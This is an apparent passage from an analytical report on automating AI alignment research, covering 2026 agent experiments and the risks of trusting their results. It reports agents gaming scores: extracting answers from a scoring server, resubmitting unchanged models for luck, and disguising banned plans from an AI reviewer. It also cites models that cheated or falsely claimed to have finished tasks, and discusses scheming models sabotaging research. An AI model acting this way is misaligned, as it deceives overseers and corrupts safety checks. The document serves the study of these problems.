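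Cotra also worries about AI systems that are extremely good at improving AI and bad at everything else, including alignment research. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar case, in which AI rapidly gets better at making its own algorithms more efficient but improves more slowly at the wider range of economically important tasks. Such systems would be less dangerous, since they would lack many of the skills needed to take over. Cotra worries, though, that they might then discover a training method that quickly produced a much more general and dangerous AI. People would have had months of warning, but no AI systems that could do alignment research in that time.

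### What the 2026 measurements show

Most measurements of how much AI speeds up research cover all of an AI company's work and don't give a separate figure for alignment. It is also easy to read too much into them. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote the code. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their value.

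Surveys give lower figures. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a controlled trial METR ran with software developers, AI slowed them down, though Cotra did not expect that result to last.

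Even if the fourfold gain per person is correct, progress would not be four times as fast. METR's estimate that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast is consistent with this. If AI made people's work four times as fast and progress twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that AI had not sped up about a third of what limits progress. The two figures describe different months and both are uncertain, so this comparison is only suggestive. A six-month window would yield one year's worth of alignment work if the pace of that work also doubled, and two years' worth if it quadrupled.

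Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now helps AI research enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that this self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the gains that AI engineers report puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use.

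On these numbers, a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. The 9% comes from reported gains, so it could be too high for the same reason as the survey figures. But Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that the return has been rising, and their model doesn't rule out reaching the threshold in the near future. That would be bad for the plan, because the time available would start to shrink faster just as the systems became most useful.

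A developer might not notice this feedback at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model of it, in which improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also happen without compounding. METR's review similarly criticises Anthropic's argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A company that waited for full automation before moving its AI labour to alignment could therefore lose much of the time available for that work.

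## What automated alignment researchers have achieved in experiments

In 2026 several teams tested whether AI agents can carry out alignment research by themselves, which company-wide productivity figures don't show. They gave agents an alignment problem, a way to score each attempt and a few days to raise the score. The agents raised their scores substantially, and they did better than human researchers where a team compared the two. Another team gave agents open research questions that had no score, and the people who had posed the questions rejected the answers.

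### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

If people ever have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, their feedback will contain mistakes that the systems could have avoided. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong AI model learns from training examples that a weaker model has labeled, some of them wrongly. A good method gets the strong model to do better than the weaker model instead of copying its mistakes.

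The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is how well the strong model does after learning from the weak one, P_weak is how well the weak model does, and P_strong is how well the strong model does after learning from correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model can reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, for a PGR of 0.5.

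In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, gave this problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes the experiment, which used two small open models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total. Leike, whose plan for superintelligence depends on this kind of automation, co-wrote the paper.

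Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The agents chose their own ideas and ran their own experiments. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, combined the teacher's labels with the strong model's guesses, and retrained the strong model on the corrected labels.

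The agents did best with a little direction. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internals. Without these, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also hurt their progress, because it led them to run full experiments before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense.

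### Repairing known faults

Agents have also worked on faults in existing models. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that, in tests, its auditing agents had uncovered hidden goals in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent for fixing the faults such audits find, starting from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of request trigger the behaviour, then generates requests of each kind, along with similar but harmless ones. It retrains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data, and adjusts the mixture after each attempt. The harmless requests matter because a model can look safe by refusing everything.

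Zhang and colleagues aimed for a failure rate below 5% with almost no loss of general ability. They tested the agent mainly on a seven-billion-parameter model with three faults: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), political bias, and a type of jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's safety training). The failure rate fell to 5.3% on kinds of sycophantic conversation that the agent had kept out of training, and from 68% to 42% on a sycophancy test from other researchers. General ability hardly changed.

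The repair worked less well on Llama 3.1, a model of similar size. Llama 3.1 lost general ability so easily that the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training mixture, which left little room for repair data. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with fixed training recipes but not with human researchers.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults for which other researchers had already built benchmarks, including deception, power seeking, made-up facts and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a score instead of doing what the user wants). The models to be repaired had between two and seven billion parameters.

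For each fault, four AI systems first surveyed the published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each experiment, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Other AI systems checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see.

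The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that left any benchmark no better than before would score zero.

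The agents' best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and up to 96% for other faults. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% for deception, averaged over several runs. The agents mostly refined ideas from the literature, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### How fair the comparisons with people were

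In the weak-to-strong study, the two researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also spent far longer on the problem. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result is therefore poor evidence that an agent is a better researcher than a person. The extra time matters little to a company deciding what to buy, since it can run more agents.

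For a broader comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten faults. The recruits proposed 30 training methods covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each, and Chen's team carried out the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

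The recruits never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them. The agents had about 150 scored attempts per fault, and their reported figure is the best of those, so noise will have pushed it up. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Some of those ideas might have worked after one round of correction. Chen and colleagues also doubt that their recruits represent the strongest researchers, since people at the leading companies may have more time and better resources. For these reasons, they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

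The difference in cost is clearer. The recruits earned $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. For roughly the price of one untested human proposal, a company could have agents spend two days proposing ideas and testing them.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they started from a human idea. They ran the agents 30 times with one and 30 times without, and found no clear difference. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where different starting points helped a lot. One likely reason is that the ten faults are well studied, so every team could already find a strong approach in the literature survey. In the jailbreak runs, teams that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but lost this advantage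 within about 20 attempts. Agents may need more guidance on problems with fewer published solutions.

In both studies, people had already chosen the problem, found or built the tests, and removed the flaws they could find in them, and the agents did not attempt any of this work. For the coding data, for example, Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess which answers were right from difficulty alone.

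### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A higher score may reflect a quirk of the test rather than a general solution, so both teams tried the agents' methods on material the agents had not optimised for.

| Method and where the agents developed it | Result there | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best weak-to-strong method, on chat data | PGR 0.97 | 0.94 on maths data, 0.47 on coding data |
| Label-correcting weak-to-strong method, on chat data | PGR 0.78 | half a point better on Claude Sonnet 4, within the noise |
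| Repair for prompt injection, on one benchmark | 71% of the gap closed | 2% closed on one other benchmark, and a result 12% worse than no repair on another |
| Repair for deception, on three sets of questions | more than 80% of the gap closed | about 28% closed in an audit |

The coding result is still twice the best human-tuned score, so the best weak-to-strong method generalised to some extent. Another of the agents' methods did well on maths, with a PGR of 0.75, but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

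The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is the only one in the weak-to-strong study that used Anthropic's real training systems. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a useful signal from the model, and that a better attempt might succeed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective. But the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, so the team seems not to have tried the method that scored 0.97 when testing Sonnet 4.

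The methods for the ten faults generalized better. For every fault, the best method beat the unrepaired model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those larger models are still small compared with commercial ones, and for some faults the unseen benchmark was only a different part of a benchmark the agents had worked on.

Much of this success came from scoring each method on several benchmarks. When agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model is processing), they found a repair that worked for the attacks in that benchmark and almost nowhere else, as the table shows. The same thing happened when three teams of agents each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

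Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool for the kind of AI-run audit that Leike relies on, which rates the worst thing a model does on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10. The winning repair for deception lowered this rating from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the rankings did slightly better, at 5.4, so the agents' later work on the deception benchmarks did not measurably improve safety in the audit. The winning repair for prompt injection cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. They report audits across the full range of scores for only these two faults, so it's hard to say which pattern is typical.

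The repairs also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The check on general ability was too coarse to catch these losses. According to an appendix in the first version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a model could lose up to about 11 points on a test and still pass the check. When Chen and colleagues revised the report, they dropped "reliably" from the title and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

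Anthropic's staff and fellows ran all of these experiments, with Claude models as the agents and often as the judges too. They have published their code, so others can repeat the work. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the weak-to-strong environment, but it studies how agents influence one another through forum posts. It replaces live scoring with stored scores, so it does not check the original result.

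### Attempts to game the score

The agents in the weak-to-strong study found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths data, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding data, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs to find out.

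Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same set of predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure of. Other agents trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next round.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. The team disqualified the cheating entries it caught, but the 0.97 is probably still a little too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could in effect practice on the test. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

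The study of ten faults was stricter, in that agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. After each run, an AI monitor read everything the agents had written, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in eight they disguised a banned plan from the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

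The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor depended partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or hide unfavourable results.

### Using a weaker model to align a stronger one

The plan to automate alignment research needs each generation of models to help align a more capable one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the hope that, if the gap between generations is small, the older model will be able to do the extra research. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this step by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (158 points to Sonnet 5's 156).

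In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Two published training recipes for open models use about 125 and 580 times as many.

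Several things made this easier than aligning a new model from scratch. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data. The agent worked to improve the same audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The plan would also require people to judge how likely the stronger model was to be scheming, which they can't do from a score on ten known faults.

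Chen and colleagues also ran the agents for a week on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, again on ten faults at once. Both models improved on every fault, but progress slowed. On the larger model, the agents found their best acceptable result on the third day and failed to beat it in 112 further attempts over the remaining 80 hours. On the smaller model, one attempt scored 48 out of 100, against 22 for the official winner, but it did so by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, which the researchers' rules prohibited.

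### Open questions without a score

Most alignment research has no numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such work, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. The first paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

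The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPUs and $3,000 of model use. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People repaired a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors had first tried. They dropped those ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, and settled for reporting that an approach did not work. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that nothing of the kind could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

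The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not revisit the choices that had caused the problems. This fits Anthropic's own finding that people are still better than AI agents at recognising dead ends.

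Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and noted that the agents gave up their more impressive claims when experiments contradicted them.

Two papers are a small sample, and only one is close to alignment research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, had spent months answering the same questions themselves, and are among the study's authors. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, are also authors, so readers might suspect the team of wanting the agents to fail. To guard against this, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, along with the agents' work and logs where they could. They also repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's software and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

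Before the results came in, twelve of the collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen. Since these specialists were too pessimistic about the engineering, their doubts about research judgement could also soon be out of date.

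### What the experiments mean for the plan's five conditions

The experiments give the most support to the condition that models can speed up alignment research before they can cause a catastrophe. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 did useful research on problems with a score, and they were far from able to take over the world. None of the studies measured how much the models sped up research, because none gave people the same tools, time and feedback as the agents.

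The experiments are also relevant to whether the usable window is long enough. A search on the ten faults needed about 150 attempts. Training takes 15 hours if each attempt lasts 30 minutes and five run at once. Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take 90 days. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

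The experiments show that useful amounts of alignment labour are cheap, but not whether developers will assign enough of it. They give more evidence about whether developers will adopt the results. A repair that needs 2,400 training examples is easy to adopt, but Wen and colleagues' trial on Sonnet 4 shows that a method can work well in a laboratory and bring no clear benefit in a commercial model.

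The remaining condition is that the results are correct or that people catch the errors that matter. People could catch errors in these experiments because they had several independent tests and kept at least one hidden from the agents. For research without a score, people have to rely on judgement to catch errors, and the only direct evidence about this is the two rejected papers.

Researchers have suggested ways to extend the agents' success on scored problems to unscored ones. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to evaluate vaguer work, such as how well a research project is planned. Those methods would have to work across subjects, but the agents' best one lost half its score when it was applied to coding instead of chat. Chen and colleagues suggest building one system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test,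 and another that predicts which new faults the next model will have. Both would let agents work on more kinds of problems, though someone would still have to notice the first examples.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might use AI reviewers to train agents to do better research, since such reviewers spotted many of the flaws in the agents' papers. But both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

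None of these studies estimates what share of alignment research already has a usable score. By Amdahl's law, that share limits how much such agents could speed up the field as a whole. A forecaster who expects a large speed-up is assuming either that researchers will find scores for most of the remaining problems or that agents will soon be able to work without scores.

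## Whether the results could be trusted

The hidden tests caught errors on scored problems, but a developer can't use them to find out whether its next, more capable model is scheming. People have to judge that from the research itself, so the plan depends on their noticing when the research is wrong.

If AI systems and people look for a way to align the next model and don't find one, the developer at least knows it has failed and can stop. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about a worse outcome, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed, and the developer concludes that a misaligned model is safe. This could happen even if no AI system is scheming. A scheming system could also sabotage the research on purpose, which would require stricter checks than honest mistakes do.

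### A probability that has to be low and correct

In the plan, each generation of AI systems helps produce the overall safety assessment of the next. The developer needs the estimated probability of scheming to be low. It also needs the estimate to be calibrated, so that if it assessed a hundred models at 1%, about one would be scheming. A wrongly low estimate is more dangerous than a wrongly high one, which would only make the developer stop unnecessarily.

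Anthropic already publishes something similar. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about. It gave four reasons for this. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests on the new ones each made such misalignment unlikely. Its work with deliberately adversarial training processes and the way it had trained these models each made it somewhat unlikely.

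Whether those four judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends partly on how independent they are. The good record of earlier models and the tests on new ones may not be independent, because if Anthropic's tests can't detect a fault, they would have missed it in the earlier models too. Anthropic also published a review of the assessment, written by Claude, the family of models being assessed.

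METR reviewed this part of the report from outside. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarizes the reviewers as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. Reviewers can hold both views as long as other evidence suggests that models are not yet very dangerous. With more capable models, the conclusion would depend much more on the methodology.

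Developers can protect themselves against a wrong assessment by monitoring a model and restricting what it can do. But those precautions work less well as models become more capable, so developers would rely most on the assessment when a mistake would do the most damage.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, such as whether a proof is valid. On a fuzzy task, the criteria are harder to state and experts may reasonably disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define one. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically wrong, and adding reviewers doesn't help much because they tend to make the same mistake.

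According to Bowkis and colleagues, one hard-to-supervise task is drawing conclusions about alignment from things researchers can measure. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, signals inside the model, or how well their methods work on deliberately misaligned models. They then have to decide how much they can infer from these results about what the model would do if it could cause a catastrophe. Combining the evidence and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort are also hard to supervise.

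Starting with the well-defined parts of alignment research doesn't avoid these judgements altogether. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour still has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situations, and how to interpret ambiguous responses. The result might depend on dozens of small decisions that people never saw.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves, as an example of experts being wrong together. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often this happens, and the paper doesn't estimate how often alignment researchers share such mistakes. A forecaster who accepts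 the argument still has to guess whether undetected errors would affect one assessment in five or one in five hundred.

### Why people might miss an AI system's errors

Human researchers make mistakes too, and their colleagues miss some of them. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of the errors AI systems make.

Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors and reviewers would catch 90 of them. Training might remove all 90. The work is then much better, but reviewers would miss the 10 errors that remain, so a clean review is very little evidence that the work is correct. Whether the agent's research is more dangerous than a human's depends on whether the 10 errors matter more than the 90 did, and on how much the clean review increases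 people's confidence.

AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent gives the file for a scheming test a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test, which few human researchers would do. Less obvious clues could also reveal the purpose, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small details of style.

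If agents produce papers much faster than people can read them, reviewers will feel pressure to skim. Agents may also start to design the metrics for alignment research, in addition to trying to improve scores on them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, humans defined the metric, performance gap recovered, before the agents tried to raise it. If an agent invented a flawed metric and nobody noticed, every later study that used it would have the same flaw. And some solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow, so people could not review them.

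There is some evidence that current models misreport their work. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Researchers detected these cases in tests where they knew the right answer, so the findings show that models will produce false results under pressure but can't show how many get past reviewers.

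### Ten studies with one flaw

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why models behave the way they do, such as that a model acts out a character it learned during training. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

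The numbers in the following example are illustrative. A developer starts with an even chance that its next model is scheming. A harmless model would pass any of the ten studies, and a scheming one would pass each with a probability of one half. Every pass therefore halves the odds of scheming, which are the chance that the model is scheming divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after n independent passes = starting odds × (1/2)ⁿ

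If the chance of scheming starts out even, ten independent passes that each halve the odds bring them down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if the studies share one flaw, so that a scheming model that passes one will pass them all, the last nine passes add no information. The odds stay at 1 to 2, a 33% chance of scheming.

Real evidence will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the studies are independent if their shared theory is right, but there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming model would pass every time.

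| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | If there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that lets any model pass | If all the studies succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 33% |
| 100 | close to zero | 9% | 33% |

In the middle case, the next 90 studies barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. A single further study that didn't rely on the theory would reduce the risk from about 9% to about 5%. Automated research will make it easy to produce another 90 studies, and someone who treats them as independent will become far too confident.

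Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make similar mistakes, and human reviewers also share biases. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique to study a model's internals. Others appear only among three or more papers, no two of which are related. Connections can also change suddenly. If the next model had an ability that many studies assumed it lacked, all of those studies would become unreliable at once.

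A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent run a small number of new studies that capture what the whole body of research found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. Safety engineers also use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on one another. These methods should help with connections that someone has thought of, but a false assumption that everyone shares, including the agents, would not appear in the diagram.

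### Why trial and error may not be enough

Scientists recover from bad judgement by testing ideas and seeing which fail. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are fairly easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the most direct test of an over-optimistic safety assessment is to deploy the model, and a failure then could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

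The conclusion is strongest for the first model that could take over. Before then, developers can deploy weaker models, discover errors in their assessments and fix their methods, as they do now. According to the paper, misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but methods that work on models below human level may stop working above it. So trial and error can improve the assessments as long as survivable mistakes resemble fatal ones. How closely they resemble each other is also a fuzzy question, and there is no safe way to check the answer.

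### The client who cannot judge the work

An earlier version of the worry focuses on the people who commission the research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people who hand alignment research to AI will be like the client in a comedy video he cites in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. He can't understand why this is impossible, and takes the expert's reluctant explanations as agreement.

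An ignorant client might misread a good expert's answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague looks inside the model and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text would usually come next. Their boss concludes that the answer can be trusted, though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. An ignorant client may also choose the wrong expert, since it takes some expertise to tell a real one from a confident fraud. And a client who doesn't realise that the work has failed has no reason to try again, so repeated attempts won't solve these problems.

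Better interfaces would help a little. Wentworth recalls an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one beside it, until someone fitted a small wheel to the end of the landing gear lever. But designing an interface for alignment research requires knowing which mistakes its users will make, which again takes expertise in alignment. Wentworth's main advice is for people to learn more about the hardest parts of the problem themselves. Even a partial understanding will help them catch more errors in the work they delegate.

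The usual reply, from Leike, is that research is often easier to evaluate than to do. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post argues that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong solution, which doesn't seem true. The reviewer still thinks people would have to move one step at a time, spend a long time thinking about what the AI proposes, and have strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company could ask its AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan.

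Carlsmith adds that the plan needs people to judge research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks humans could eventually solve alignment unaided must also think that humans can recognise a solution. But he concedes that people judging a colleague's work usually know the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may have less reason to believe that of an AI system. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing research is good, so it isn't obvious whose standard of top-level work the AI would have to meet.

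Both sides are right about some kinds of research. A mathematician can often check in a day a proof that took a year to find. Finding the errors in subtly wrong code may take longer than rewriting it, as one programmer complained in a discussion of Clymer's proposal. The experts who rejected two papers by AI agents in the 2026 experiment found the flaws easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. Their success shows that checking can work where people already know a lot. On questions no human has worked through, reviewers would be more like Wentworth's ignorant client.

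### Training AI systems to seek the truth

If people don't know how to do some research, training an AI system on their judgements may only teach it their mistakes. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out". He recalls Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate over how fast AI would take off, in which both made reasonable points and many onlookers couldn't tell who was right. A clever AI system might leave its developers just as uncertain.

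Clymer proposes rewarding AI systems for how they reach conclusions, whatever the conclusions are. Human graders would judge whether an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who can guide a moving stone but don't place it on the target. The developer would train several agents in slightly different ways, have them research and debate important questions, such as whether to deploy a model, and then combine their answers.

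The developer could test the method before relying on it, for example by keeping everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training data and checking whether the agent could forecast later events or rediscover later scientific results. Clymer argues that the agents would only need to reach better conclusions than people would without them.

Clymer says this fails if the agents are badly misaligned. An agent that has learned to seek approval would look truthful on questions people can check but become less truthful on others. For example, it might learn a lot about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear. So developers would first need to rule out serious misalignment near human level, and the agents would have to stay honest as their work became more complex. Clymer hopes they would monitor and correct one another. A critic in the comments thinks this wrongly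 assumes that agents either plot or are basically fine. The critic expects most to be somewhere in between, with unsettled goals, and thinks a large group of them could drift in directions no one intended.

Honesty alone might not be enough either. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, distinguishes AI systems that don't try hard to solve alignment from systems that try but aren't good enough. People notice the lack of effort even on easy tasks. Once developers fix it, the systems may seem aligned but still produce solutions that look good to humans and to the systems themselves but aren't. Dai thinks this could be the more serious problem because it is harder to notice.

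The proposal best answers the worry that AI systems must repeat their teachers' opinions, because agents that rediscovered results from after their training data ended would clearly have learned more than that. It does less about correlated evidence. Agents trained in slightly different ways by one developer will probably share many errors, so agreement among ten of them could be little better evidence than the opinion of one. Clymer also sets a different standard from Bowkis and colleagues. He asks whether the agents do better than humans would. If humans would have made a fatal mistake, agents that make it slightly less often would pass his test but might still approve a model that takes over.

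In the same discussion, another commenter points out that these conditions apply to deferring to AI systems completely. The commenter says that agents that could finish week-long machine learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might still speed up safety work five to ten times. Clymer's critic replies that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the research, and doubts that they do. Human researchers using AI in this way would still catch errors at their own pace, which would make the results safer but the speed-up smaller.

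### Experiments first, concepts later

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In what he calls "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, in which he includes physics, biology and mathematics, they check whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, or whether a proof is correct. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, allows neither kind of check. Forecasts of the distant future have a true answer, but people don't learn it in time.

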